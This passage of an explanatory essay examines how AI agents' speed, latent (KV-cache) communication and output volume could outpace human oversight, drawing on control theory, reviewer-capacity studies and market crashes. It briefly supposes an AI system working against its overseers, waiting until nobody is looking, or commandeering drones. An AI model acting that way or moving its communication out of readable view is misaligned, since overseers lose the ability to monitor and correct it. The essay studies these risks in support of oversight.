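At 39 bits per second, the rate of speech, it would take about 13,000 years. In an interview excerpt on CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton's own figure is on the order of a trillion bits for a trillion connections. That would take 2.5 seconds over the link and about 800 years by speech.

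No teacher would recite a trillion numbers, so a fairer comparison starts from what a person can learn. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who absorbed 10 bits per second, day and night for 100 years, would take in about $3 \times 10^{10}$ bits. The link could carry that many bits in less than a tenth of a second.

Sharing weights is an extremely inefficient way to send facts, though. A book of 100,000 words, at 12 bits per word, contains about 1.2 million bits. A copy of the model that had studied only this book might still have to send 16 trillion bits of weight changes, about 13 million times as many. But if it sent the book instead, every other copy would have to study it, and sharing weights saves them that work.

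Averaging weights also works only if all the copies have the same architecture (the same arrangement of layers and connections) and started from the same set of weights, because the weight at each position has to do the same job in every copy. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models therefore couldn't pool their learning this way even if the companies wanted them to.

Hinton has compared copies of an AI model to 10,000 people who all know something as soon as one of them learns it. *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?"), an article in the South Korean news outlet OhmyNews, argues that this description misleads the public, because the models people use every day don't learn from conversations by changing their weights. They store earlier messages and consult them, while the weights stay the same until the company releases a new version. The article also objects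 that different machines rarely produce results that agree to the last digit, and that what two copies learn may push the same weight in opposite directions.

The objection about everyday use is correct, and it limits Hinton's argument a good deal. The other two are weaker. Averaging tolerates small differences in the arithmetic, and it also settles disagreements between copies, though crudely. Companies already rely on it in training, when many chips work through different data and combine the results. So the sharing Hinton describes is real, but in current products it happens mainly before release, and an agent that discovers something useful after that has to tell the others some other way.

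### What agents send one another now

AI systems usually communicate with one another in text. *Beyond tokens* (2026) describes a typical arrangement in which a planner proposes a strategy, a critic replies and a coder edits the plan, all in text. *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) goes further and describes deployed systems as coordinating exclusively through natural language. The standard protocols for connecting agents to tools and to other agents, such as MCP and A2A, also carry text.

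By the measure that puts human speech at 39 bits per second, Claude Fable 5.1 sends about 800, because it is 21 times as fast as speech. GPT-5.6 Sol in its Ultrafast mode sends nearly 9,000. A 400-gigabit-per-second link could carry about 45 million times as much as Sol produces in that mode.

Agents have other advantages over people in conversation. One message can go to a thousand recipients, and an agent can forward a long file without retyping it. Agents also read much faster than they write. In a timing test in *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025), a small model took 1,312 milliseconds to write an 80-token message. The receiving model read 332 tokens, including the message, in 32 milliseconds, about 170 times as fast per token. A model can read a whole passage in parallel, so writing is the slow part of a conversation between agents.

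### Passing on internal states instead of words

One way around this is for agents to share their internal state instead of writing text. As a language model reads, each of its layers computes lists of numbers for every token and stores them for use in processing later tokens. This store, called the KV cache (for "keys" and "values"), serves as the model's working memory. When an agent sends text, it reduces its internal state to words, and the recipient has to build a new cache from them. Each word the sender picks also discards alternatives it found nearly as likely. If the sender passes on the cache itself, the recipient can continue from where the sender stopped. Researchers call this latent communication, and *Beyond tokens* points to a list of more than 15 methods.

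*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes LatentMAS, a system whose agents use text only for the final answer. Each agent feeds the numbers from its last layer back in as its next input, for up to 80 steps, then passes its whole cache to the next agent. One version runs a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver in sequence. Zou and colleagues tested the system with five small open models, of 3 to 14 billion parameters, on nine sets of questions in mathematics, science, common sense and programming. It was 4 to 4.3 times as fast as the same kind of team using text, with up to 14.6% higher accuracy.

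They also calculate that one latent step could hold as much information as 236 to 471 tokens of text, depending on the model's size and an assumption about how models represent ideas. The measured speedup was about a hundredth of that.

LatentMAS needs no extra training because all of its agents run the same model. Copies of a model can use each other's caches directly, as *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) explains, while different models generally need a translator. The condition on Hinton's argument is stricter, because a translator can help with caches but not with averaging.

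Fu and colleagues built such a translator, called Cache-to-Cache. It trains a small neural network to convert one model's cache into a form that another can use, and to decide which layers of the second model should receive it. It worked between models of different sizes and from different developers. Accuracy was about 3 to 5% higher than with text, and answers came 2.5 times as fast on average. In the timing test mentioned above, a pair of models took 1,596 milliseconds per question using text and 445 using caches. The second model took only 308 working alone, so sharing caches would be worth the extra time only if it improved the answers.

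Cache-to-Cache works best when both models have the same text, but agents usually know different things, which is why they need to communicate. *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) introduces a translator that sends a compressed summary of whatever the recipient doesn't have. In early experiments with different contexts, it ran 8.5 times as fast as text and produced 23% more answers that exactly matched the correct one. The translator takes up 13 megabytes, compared with 956 for the version of Cache-to-Cache used in the comparison.

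These experiments show that the technique works and that developers have a commercial reason to adopt it, because faster answers with fewer tokens cost less. But they all used short question-and-answer tasks or small models, so we can't infer from them what a thousand frontier agents could do with a shared working memory over a week.

### What people lose when they can't read the messages

If a team of agents deletes the wrong database, an engineer can open the log and find the message where the planner misnamed it. The engineer can search thousands of messages for the same mistake, or have another AI system do it. If the agents exchanged KV caches instead of text, the log would contain only long tables of numbers.

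Nobody can yet turn those numbers back into words reliably. *HyLaT* (2026) presents a compromise in which agents exchange both text and internal states, so that people can read part of the conversation. It acknowledges that the other part is still very difficult to decode, and describes the balance between readability and performance as an open problem. Any pressure for speed would therefore tend to shift content out of the readable part.

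Tampering is also harder to notice in a cache than in a text message, where a person may see that an instruction is strange. *KVMARK* (2026) observes that earlier work on passing caches between agents didn't check whether anyone had altered them on the way. It proposes a hidden mark that breaks if somebody changes the cache. The mark would reveal the tampering, but not what the original or altered cache meant.

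Readable messages don't guarantee safety, because an agent can leave out what actually determined its decision, and no team of people could read everything a thousand agents write. But text lets people take samples and investigate afterwards, which is one reason many safety researchers want developers to keep AI reasoning readable. Lawrence wanted machines that explain themselves in human terms, and latent communication removes the explanations that agents currently produce as a side effect of working together.

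### Does a wider channel make agents more capable?

People who make the speed argument often confuse bandwidth with ability. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) distinguishes three requirements for a group of agents to benefit from communication: the format must preserve the information the decision needs, the senders must pick out the relevant evidence, and the recipients must use it correctly. Bandwidth helps mainly with the first, and even there a narrow channel may be enough.

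Suppose an alarm is genuine only if exactly one of two sensors has tripped, and each sensor is equally likely to have tripped or not. Two agents each see one sensor. If each reports only the probability that the alarm is genuine, both will say 50%, and combining the reports will teach them nothing, however fast their link is. They can work out whether the alarm is genuine if each instead reports what its sensor shows, which takes one bit.

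Recipients don't always use what they get, either. Zhang and Emu (2026) tested this in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* by giving the recipient in LatentMAS either the cache for the problem it was working on, the cache for a different problem of about the same length, or nothing. If the content matters, the wrong cache should be much less useful than the right one.

On MATH-500, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the right cache raised the score of a 4-billion-parameter model by 15 percentage points. A cache from another problem raised it by 8.3, so more than half of the improvement had nothing to do with what the sender had worked out about that problem. On GSM8K, a set of easier problems, a cache from another problem lowered the score by 6.2 points and the relevant content restored 5.2, so the right cache left the score only one point lower. With an 8-billion-parameter model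 both effects were reversed, although that test used only 60 problems and the estimates are less certain.

Zhang and Emu suggest several reasons why a team might improve without any real transfer of information, including the extra computation that communication involves. They also cite experiments in which a compressed cache worked at least as well as the full one. In one method that *KVMARK* describes, the sender keeps only 10 to 20% of the positions. If recipients can do without most of the message, channel width does not limit these teams.

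This also counts against the more dramatic prediction in the forum post *Mindmeld* that AI systems left to themselves may merge into a single mind. The post proposes that bandwidth and accurate copying determine whether separate entities stay separate. But it acknowledges that the 10 terabits per second of the best optical fibre is probably far too high an estimate for AI communication, because the systems couldn't process information that quickly. Copies of a model that average their weights during training do merge in a sense. But evidence from Zhang and Emu suggests that agents at work can have another agent's entire working memory and still make limited use of it.

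On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, Zou and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of four that communicated in text. The team scored 1.0, 3.5 and 1.8 percentage points higher for models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, respectively, but wrote about three times as many tokens. Single agents already scored over 95%, so harder tasks might leave room for larger gains. But Zhang and Emu also report the findings of Cemri and colleagues, who examined more than 1,600 records of agent teams at work in 2025. The teams were often barely better than single agents, and misunderstandings between agents were one of the three main kinds of failure.

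Extra agents help most when the work divides into parts, as it did for the subagents that built an operating system, or when each agent knows something the others don't. They can do harm by repeating each other's mistakes. Another study that Zhang and Emu cite, by Huang and colleagues in 2026, found that agents that talk to each other may agree because they influenced one another, but a method that measures confidence by counting votes still treats their agreement as evidence. If nine out of ten copies of a model support an answer after a discussion, they may have found separate reasons for it or spread the same error among themselves.

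## Why would a difference in speed weaken human control?

Overseeing a machine takes time. The delay does little harm if an error stays the same size, but if the error grows or nobody can undo it, a correction that would have worked earlier may fail. A faster machine leaves people less time to act and produces more work than they can check.

### Wiener's argument

Wiener accepted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but he argued that if they understand it only after it has finished its task, they can't prevent the consequences. He was arguing against a common belief of the 1950s that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, so they can always step in and change what it does. His counterexample was a checkers program that analyzed its past games and changed how much weight it gave to each feature of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of play,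 it could beat the person who had programmed it.

People control things by feedback. They act, observe the result and adjust. To control a machine, they need to be able to change its course and to know in time that it needs changing. Wiener compares a lack of feedback to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which the muscles and motor nerves may be sound, but the patient can't stand up because they no longer receive signals from the muscles and tendons about the body's position. Similarly, someone with a working off switch may find out too late that they should have used it.

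Another of Wiener's examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt, with an enormous stock of unsaleable bottles, before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. This can happen without anything in the factory moving at electronic speed, as long as the bottles pile up faster than the owner finds out about them.

Wiener concludes that if a machine's action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people lack the data to intervene before it is complete, they had better be quite sure they have given it the purpose they really want. Making a system's aims and behaviour match what people intend is what AI researchers now call the alignment problem. Both conditions matter, because people can repair the results of a fast action if it is reversible, and they may have time to stop an irreversible one if it is slow.

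He adds that the same problem arises whenever two controllers work together on very different time scales, whichever is faster. His example is a scientist's place in the history of science, where 50 years are like a day in one person's life. The scientist is the faster partner here, and can see too little of that history to check properly whether it serves the ends they care about. By the same reasoning, an automated monitor could lose track of a much faster AI system.

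### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, the IBM computer scientist behind the best-known checkers program of the time, published a refutation in *Science* in September 1960. He argued that a machine has no will of its own. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or follow from rules the programmer laid down, and apart from the occasional malfunction, it produces only what people put into it. He does not seem to have changed his mind. In later comments in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, he praised an earlier paper of Wiener's as level-headed and regretted Wiener's "later obsession with the dangers of automation".

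Wiener's argument doesn't require machines to have a will, which is the claim Samuel mostly disputes. The bottle factory has no will and does exactly what its program specifies, yet its owner still goes bankrupt. Samuel could fairly blame the owner for giving it the wrong instructions, but that wouldn't help the owner discover the mistake any sooner. Samuel's point about rules also no longer holds up well, because developers don't write the rules that a modern AI model follows. They train it on data, and nobody can reliably work out from the resulting weights what it will do.

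### When correction arrives too late

Engineers have a simple model of late correction. Let $x$ be the size of an error, $a$ the rate at which it grows when nobody intervenes, $k$ the strength of the correction and $d$ the delay before the correction takes effect:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a\,x(t) - k\,x(t-d)$$

The first term makes the error grow in proportion to its current size. The second corrects it in proportion to its size a time $d$ earlier, because that is the latest information the controller could use.

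Without a delay, any $k$ larger than $a$ will shrink the error to nothing. With a delay, the correction can also be too strong. It continues for a while after the error has gone, and so pushes things too far the other way. Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025), in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*, show that the correction works only if

$$d < \frac{\arccos(a/k)}{\sqrt{k^2-a^2}}$$

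The right-hand side is less than $1/a$ for every $k$ above $a$. Once $a \times d$ reaches 1, no strength of correction works.

| Growth rate × delay | Strengths that work, as multiples of $a$ |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | between 1 and about 15 |
| 0.5 | between 1 and 2.54 |
| 0.9 | between 1 and 1.17 |
| 1 or more | none |

Suppose an AI purchasing agent mistakes its own large orders for rising demand, so that any gap between actual and planned stock doubles every ten hours. A manager adjusts the orders using figures that are five hours old ($d = 5$). The growth rate $a$ is about 0.07 per hour, so $a \times d$ is 0.35. The manager has plenty of room for misjudgement, because any correction strength between 1 and 3.9 times $a$ will shrink the gap.

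Now suppose the whole process runs ten times as fast, while the manager's figures are still five hours old. The gap doubles every hour, and $a \times d$ rises to 3.5. An uncorrected gap grows to 32 times its reported size in the five hours before a correction takes effect. If the manager corrects gently, a surplus keeps growing, but if the manager corrects harshly, the stock swings between surplus and shortage by a larger amount each time. To regain control in this way, the manager would have to act on figures less than 87 minutes old, because the delay must generally be shorter than about 1.44 doubling times.

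This model assumes that errors grow. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists ways an AI agent's errors can grow. The agent may store a wrong result and use it again, or one mistake may affect several later steps. Other errors don't grow. A wrong figure in an unread report can be corrected days later without harm, however quickly the agent wrote it. If a process returns to normal by itself, people can respond at any time.

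### How far prediction helps

The limit of 1 applies to a controller that responds only to the last known size of the error. Kunisch and Rodrigues propose using a controller with an accurate model, which can do better. This controller starts from its current estimate, allows for corrections already made but not yet in effect, and corrects for the error it predicts will exist when a new correction takes effect. If the model and the measurements were perfect, the manager could deal with the fast purchasing agent despite the five-hour delay.

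Imperfect measurements also limit control, because a small error in a prediction's starting point grows over the course of the prediction. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (Leong and Doyle, 2016) shows that in the worst case a system of this kind amplifies measurement noise by a factor of at least $e^{ad}$, whatever controller it uses. Its example is a person balancing a stick on one hand, with a typical delay of 0.3 seconds between seeing the stick move and responding. By the paper's formula, the factor is at least 3 for a light stick one metre long and at least 10 for one of 25 centimetres, which is harder to balance because it tips over faster.

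People can balance the metre stick even though $a \times d$ is slightly above 1, because they consider how quickly it is tipping as well as how far, which amounts to a simple prediction. For the fast purchasing agent, the factor is at least 32. At an $a \times d$ of 10, it would be at least 22,000, and prediction would be useless in practice.

The manager may also not know how long the delay is, since it depends on when somebody happens to look at the figures. In *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants*, Middleton and Miller (2007) prove that if errors grow by themselves, any controller with fixed linear rules can tolerate only a limited amount of uncertain delay. Rules that change over time can avoid this limit in theory.

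*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes that a controller who is too slow to react may have to act on predictions, but that people may predict a fast, complex AI system poorly. The system might also work against them, perhaps without their knowledge, and wait to act until nobody is looking. The outcome would then depend partly on which side can observe, decide and act sooner.

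### Does harm grow as fast as a computer can think?

The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch uses a slow-motion video of people to explain why speed alone could be dangerous. He thinks digital minds might eventually be ten million times faster than people, the full ratio of their switching rates. To such minds, people would seem as motionless as plants or rocks. Critch describes the video as slowed down around 100 times. Judging by the frame rates, the true figure is probably nearer 26, and the people in it already look almost still.

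Critch tried the comparison on about 30 people, showing the video to half of them. Those who saw it seemed to spend longer thinking of ways things could go wrong. This suggests that the comparison is persuasive, but doesn't show that it is accurate. Switching rates don't determine thinking speed. Present agents usually complete whole tasks at no more than about ten times human speed. At that speed, a five-minute wait for approval would feel like 50 minutes, so the person giving approval would seem more like a slow colleague than a plant.

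Critics also object that physical action doesn't speed up when thought does. A drone that flew 100 times faster would need 10,000 times as much kinetic energy, because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed. An AI system that took over existing drones would still have to aim, move and refuel them, and wait for repairs. If it needed people's help, it would have to persuade them at the speed of human conversation.

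This objection is right about many harms. In the model, the growth rate $a$ depends on the slowest step the system can't skip. If the harm requires a new factory, people may have months to notice, however fast the system planned it. But deleting files, moving money and spreading malicious code don't require one. A fast system could also hold a thousand phone conversations at once and hire people to act for it. Each conversation would run at ordinary speed and give somebody a chance to become suspicious, but the whole plan would advance much faster than one person could manage.

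Competition might also remove some of the slow steps. If waiting for people puts a business at a disadvantage, its managers have a reason to let the AI system proceed without waiting.

A fast AI system would not necessarily be indifferent to people, although the comparison with plants also suggests it would be. Gardeners move far faster than their plants and still look after them. Whether the system would treat people well depends on its aims, and its speed affects how long people have to discover that those aims are wrong.

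### Sandberg's two gaps

Sandberg uses the term "cybernetic feedback shift" for the abrupt change that occurs when a controller becomes fast enough to keep up with what it controls. Someone who steers a boat with slow reactions will oversteer, and the boat will sway from side to side. With faster reactions, they can hold it steady. A controller that falls behind can also suddenly become worse than no control. If the process and the controller both become ten times faster, nothing changes. The model gives the same result, since $a$ rises tenfold and $d$ falls tenfold, so their product stays the same.

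Organisations face this problem too. An empire can't hold a province if rebels there can build up an army before troops arrive from the capital. One solution is to give local governors enough power to respond at once. The equivalent for AI would be automated monitors that work at machine speed, but somebody would have to make sure they stay loyal, as with the governors.

Sandberg distinguishes two gaps that open up as computers get faster. The cybernetic gap opens when computation outpaces control, so people can't follow what the system is doing or respond to it in time. The ethical gap opens when computation outpaces the human world, so people can't decide in time what the system ought to do. Drone pilots experience the ethical gap when their equipment becomes so fast that they are its slowest part. They need time to exercise moral responsibility, but others will blame them for poor performance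 as well as for a wrong decision.

Nuclear warning shows how the cybernetic gap differs from the ethical gap. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, which is just long enough for leaders to talk on the phone. Between Islamabad and Delhi, it takes about five minutes. A better computer might detect the launch sooner, but it wouldn't help leaders decide any faster whether the launch was an accident. Letting the computer respond by itself would close the cybernetic gap but make the ethical gap much worse, because the computer would act on orders that nobody had time to reconsider.

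A similar mismatch can develop over months. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a "control lag", in which important changes to AI systems come faster than people can assess and respond to them. If a company gave its agents new tools every month but needed three months to evaluate each change, it would always be running agents it hadn't finished testing. Safeguards may still work despite the lag, because existing restrictions may already cover a change, and the company can postpone the change until testing is complete.

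### Responses planned in advance

The intervention window is the time between when someone could first notice a harmful process and when they could last stop it. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) treats the ability to act in time to change the outcome as a separate condition of meaningful human control. Someone with full authority over a system may still be unable to act in time.

People can make better use of a short window by deciding beforehand what to do. Sandberg calls such responses "cached" actions, and thinks they would matter most if AI advanced at a medium pace, leaving too little time to deliberate carefully but enough to carry out a plan. If an operator needs two minutes to notice a fault, an hour to choose a response and a minute to carry it out, a written rule can cut the total from 63 minutes to three, though it can't shorten the time needed to notice the fault. The rule also narrows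 the ethical gap, because people can debate it before an emergency.

Even these short delays can be too long. According to *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026), the security company CrowdStrike documented a case in which intruders moved from one computer to another within 27 seconds. The paper calls it an "architectural impossibility" for people to notice such a move, evaluate it, escalate it to a superior and act in that time. That seems right for decisions made during the attack, but people could decide in advance which signs should make software disconnect a computer. The 27-second figure comes from a company that sells security products.

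Japan's earthquake warning system automatically stops trains before the shaking reaches them. This works well, but it is an unusually easy case, because stopping the trains is nearly always the right response and a false alarm does little harm.

Choosing the trigger is harder when the danger could take many forms. Sandberg says the trigger should be a condition that the system can measure well and that is both necessary and sufficient for stopping. A condition that isn't sufficient causes false alarms, and one that isn't necessary misses real dangers. Stock exchanges halt trading automatically after certain price movements, but Sandberg warns that such a rule stops only the events that somebody described in advance and may give people a false sense of security.

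### How much can one person check?

Supervisors also have to deal with the amount of work that AI systems produce. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes this limit with three quantities: the number of outputs that need review ($V$), the time needed to review each one properly ($L$) and the reviewers' total available time ($C$). Reviewers can keep up only if

$$V \times L \le C$$

Suppose a reviewer has seven hours a day and needs five minutes to review each piece of work. The reviewer can then check 84 pieces a day. If a person takes an hour to produce each piece, one reviewer can keep up with about ten people working eight-hour days. An agent that works ten times as fast and never stops produces 240 pieces a day, so it needs nearly three reviewers. A thousand such agents would need about 2,900.

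A company that doesn't hire more reviewers has to review each item less, which makes review less reliable. But missed errors increase with volume even if reliability stays the same. Say 1% of the work is wrong and reviewers catch 90% of the errors. With one agent, an error gets past them about every four days. With a thousand agents and enough reviewers to check everything, 240 errors get past them every day. *Flow-by-Flow* adds that an institution learns only from the errors it detects, so it may not know how many it is missing.

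Asking people to approve more actions can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two guards, programs that send an AI agent's risky actions to a human reviewer. One sends five actions a day and the other sends 500. In a seven-hour day, the reviewer has 84 minutes for each action from the first guard and 50 seconds for each action from the second. The second guard may catch more of the dangerous actions, but it uses up the reviewer's attention on routine ones.

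It is not always clear which actions the guard should pass on. When reviewers labelled 125 agent actions by risk, their agreement was only 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

*Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites reports that officers in wartime approved the outputs of AI-assisted targeting systems in as little as 20 seconds, using that time mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic. A human was formally in charge, but the officers neither examined nor understood how the system had classified people.

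Clearer displays don't necessarily help people judge an agent's work more accurately. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) presents three studies in which people looked for errors in an agent's work. With the usual display, a long list of the agent's steps and summaries, they missed small errors with large effects. An interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions made them faster at finding errors and more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 36 people who supervised a coding agent were also confident but missed hidden defects, because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault.

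These results may not hold in practice. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most research on the subject is either theoretical or uses artificial checking tasks. Someone who knows a codebase well and has to maintain it might notice more than a volunteer in an experiment, or might be less patient when checking.

A survey by Pan and colleagues, cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found that 68% of deployed AI agent systems run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Intervening that often would hardly be practical with a thousand agents working for eight days, like those that built the operating system. In a survey cited by *Governing at Machine Speed*, organisations reported 82% confidence in their ability to govern their agents but were actively monitoring only 47.1% of them.

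Another option is to make the agents wait. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a maximum workload for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the system should slow down, pause its less important agents or bring in more reviewers. Automatic rules can handle low-risk, reversible actions, while people examine irreversible or unfamiliar ones. Making agents wait protects the quality of review but gives up some of the speed that made them attractive.

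The choice of AI system also affects how much work people have to review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 29.6% of its work and the other 39.2%, about a third more. A buyer who compared only their accuracy would have missed this difference.

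### How supervision erodes the skills it needs

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people also get worse at supervising AI the longer they do it. They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. The more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when it fails and they have to take over. Mitchell and colleagues describe several ways this could happen with AI agents:

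- A user who has to approve one request after another stops reading them carefully. This is known as approval fatigue.
- A user who no longer does the underlying work gets worse at it, and a beginner may never learn it well enough to judge the agent's output.
- A user who only watches loses track of what the agent is doing. To intervene, they first have to work out what has happened.
- If developers use approvals to train the next version, they reward whatever tired users approve. The agent may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make users still less careful.

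Losing track of the agent also makes the speed problem worse. In the delayed-feedback model, the time a user needs to catch up adds to $d$, so the user can lose control of the agent even if it gets no faster.

The evidence is stronger for some of these effects than for others. Developers have described approval fatigue and loss of attention, and both are consistent with decades of research on automation. One study found that experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to match what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The evidence of lasting damage to people's skills comes largely from uses of AI other than supervising agents. For example, one study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this does not show that supervisors of agents lose their judgement. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop only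 as a possibility.

One objection that Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions while a plan is still running. This shows that the new task is harder, but not that people can't learn it. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these are necessary, but warn that an explanation can be wrong and can increase trust when it shouldn't. The interface that made people more confident but no more accurate supports this warning.

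Others think that human oversight will become unnecessary once AI systems are well aligned. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. Under the European Union's AI Act, for instance, people who oversee high-risk systems are expected to watch for their own over-reliance on a system and to be able to override it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that the Act's approach is poorly suited to systems meant to run largely without human involvement.

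Mitchell and colleagues suggest many remedies. Reviewers can record their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation. Employers can schedule breaks, rotate staff between tasks and drop productivity targets that reward quick approval. They can also plant known errors in the agent's work to measure how reliably reviewers catch them, rather than guess. Reviewers can regularly do the underlying work without AI to preserve their skills, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* likewise recommends reserving some decisions for people.

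Most of these remedies take time away from reviewing. The reviewer who could check 84 items a day would average 67 if they spent one day in five working without AI. An employer under pressure to keep up with fast agents might well cancel that day first, because the backlog would shrink immediately and the loss of skill might not show until something went wrong.

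## What has happened where machines already outran the people in charge?

Machines in stock markets, cars and railways have acted faster than their supervisors for decades. The harm mostly stayed small where an automatic limit stopped the machine within seconds, or where the machine had only one simple task. Human delays often lasted days rather than seconds. In two of the worst cases, staff received a warning before the harm began and did not act on it.

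### The crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour. According to the official account, reproduced in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. in New York. An E-mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The company left the selling to a program that aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, whatever the price.

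High trading volume usually means there are many buyers, but it can also come from nervous traders passing the same contracts back and forth. The program then sells faster just as real buyers become scarce. By 2:45, it had sold about 35,000 contracts, or more than 40 per second. Offers to buy had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

At 2:45:28, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers stopped all trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Many investors leave standing orders to sell if a price falls to a certain level, and each of these sales can push the price low enough to trigger the next. The exchange's safeguard pauses trading when such a cascade would move the E-mini by more than six index points, roughly half a percent. During the pause, traders can enter, change and cancel orders, but no trade goes through until the market reopens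 with an auction. After the E-mini reopened, its price steadied and soon began to rise.

The five-second pause began without anyone having to decide on it, and it worked because it interrupted a self-reinforcing fall. Five seconds is barely long enough for a person to read a screen, so most of the new orders presumably came from other programs.

It covered only the E-mini, though. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 other securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08. People dealt with the damage afterwards, and some of the day's trades were void by the evening, according to *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2018).

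Kirilenko and colleagues also found that high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very rapidly and hold little for long, didn't change their pattern of trading when prices fell. The firms that acted as go-betweens, fast and slow, never held more than 6,000 contracts in total, and the fund wanted to sell 75,000. A market can therefore crash without any program malfunctioning, if one program sells more than the others can buy.

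Understanding the crash took far longer than the crash itself. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* lists preliminary findings from 18 May and final ones from 30 September, nearly five months after the event. (The CFTC is the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US futures markets.)

### How trading halts work and what they miss

US exchanges already had rules in 2010 for halting the whole market, but the fall in prices wasn't broad enough to trigger them. In *New Measures to Address Market Volatility*, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock market, describes what came next.

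- From June 2010, trading in a single share paused for five minutes if its price moved sharply within five minutes. This applied first to companies in the S&P 500 and a year later to all listed shares.
- In 2013, price bands replaced those pauses. Nobody can trade a share too far above or below its average price over the previous five minutes. The narrowest band is 5% each way, and bands double in width around the opening and close. If the price doesn't move back inside its band within 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.
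- The thresholds for halting the whole market came down from falls of 10%, 20% and 30% in a day to 7%, 13% and 20%. The first two stop trading for 15 minutes, unless it is already late in the afternoon, and the third stops it until the next day.

Suppose a share has averaged $100 over the past five minutes and has a 5% band. If a faulty program offers it at $60, the sale is automatically blocked because nobody may trade below $95. Under the 2010 rule, the $60 trade would have gone through and then halted trading in a healthy share. If the price stays stuck at $95 for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes so that people can find out what is going on. The exchange can add another five minutes if buy and sell orders are badly out of balance, according to *Guardrails for Market Volatility*, a guide from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers.

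The bands follow the price, so they miss slow falls. A share that loses 1% every minute is never more than about 2.5% below its five-minute average, so it would stay inside a 5% band while losing 45% of its value in an hour. This is probably the least worrying gap, since an hour gives people time to react. The bands also don't cover shares that trade outside the exchanges.

A halt in one place can also cause trouble in another. On the morning of 24 August 2015, the most heavily traded US fund was down more than 5% before the stock market opened, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). It was an exchange-traded fund, a basket of shares that investors trade like a single share. Safeguards against a sell-off kept nearly half of the shares held by such funds from starting to trade on time on the New York Stock Exchange, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report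 revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Without prices for those shares, traders couldn't tell what the funds were worth. Fund prices plunged, which set off 1,278 further halts.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Trading halts protect prices across a market, but a firm can still be harmed by its own software. The single-share pauses were already in force on 1 August 2012, when the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million unintended orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

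The SEC (2013) traced the accident to two mistakes. In 2005, Knight moved a section of code in its router, the program that sent orders to the exchanges. This broke a function that Knight no longer intended to use but had left in place. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code incorrectly, and some customer orders triggered the old function. It couldn't detect when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more orders.

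The router sent about 19,000 orders for each of the 212 customer orders it was trying to fill, or nearly 1,500 per second overall, and Knight ended up trading 397 million shares. Prices swung erratically in more than 140 stocks, Finextra reports. Knight lost an average of about $10 million per minute over the 45 minutes. At that rate, stopping the router after five minutes would have limited the loss to around $50 million.

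But Knight had a much better chance to intervene earlier, before the first bad order went out, when a correction would have cost almost nothing. Before the market opened that morning, one of its internal systems sent a group of staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and identified an error. Nobody acted on them, which is understandable because Knight hadn't designed them as alerts.

Knight also lacked simple automatic checks. Its software didn't compare the orders leaving the router with those that had gone in. The router received 212 orders, so even a generous limit of ten outgoing orders for each incoming one would have stopped it within about two seconds. Knight hadn't connected the account that received the shares to its automated limits on the firm's total exposure, and its staff had no adequate written instructions for such an emergency.

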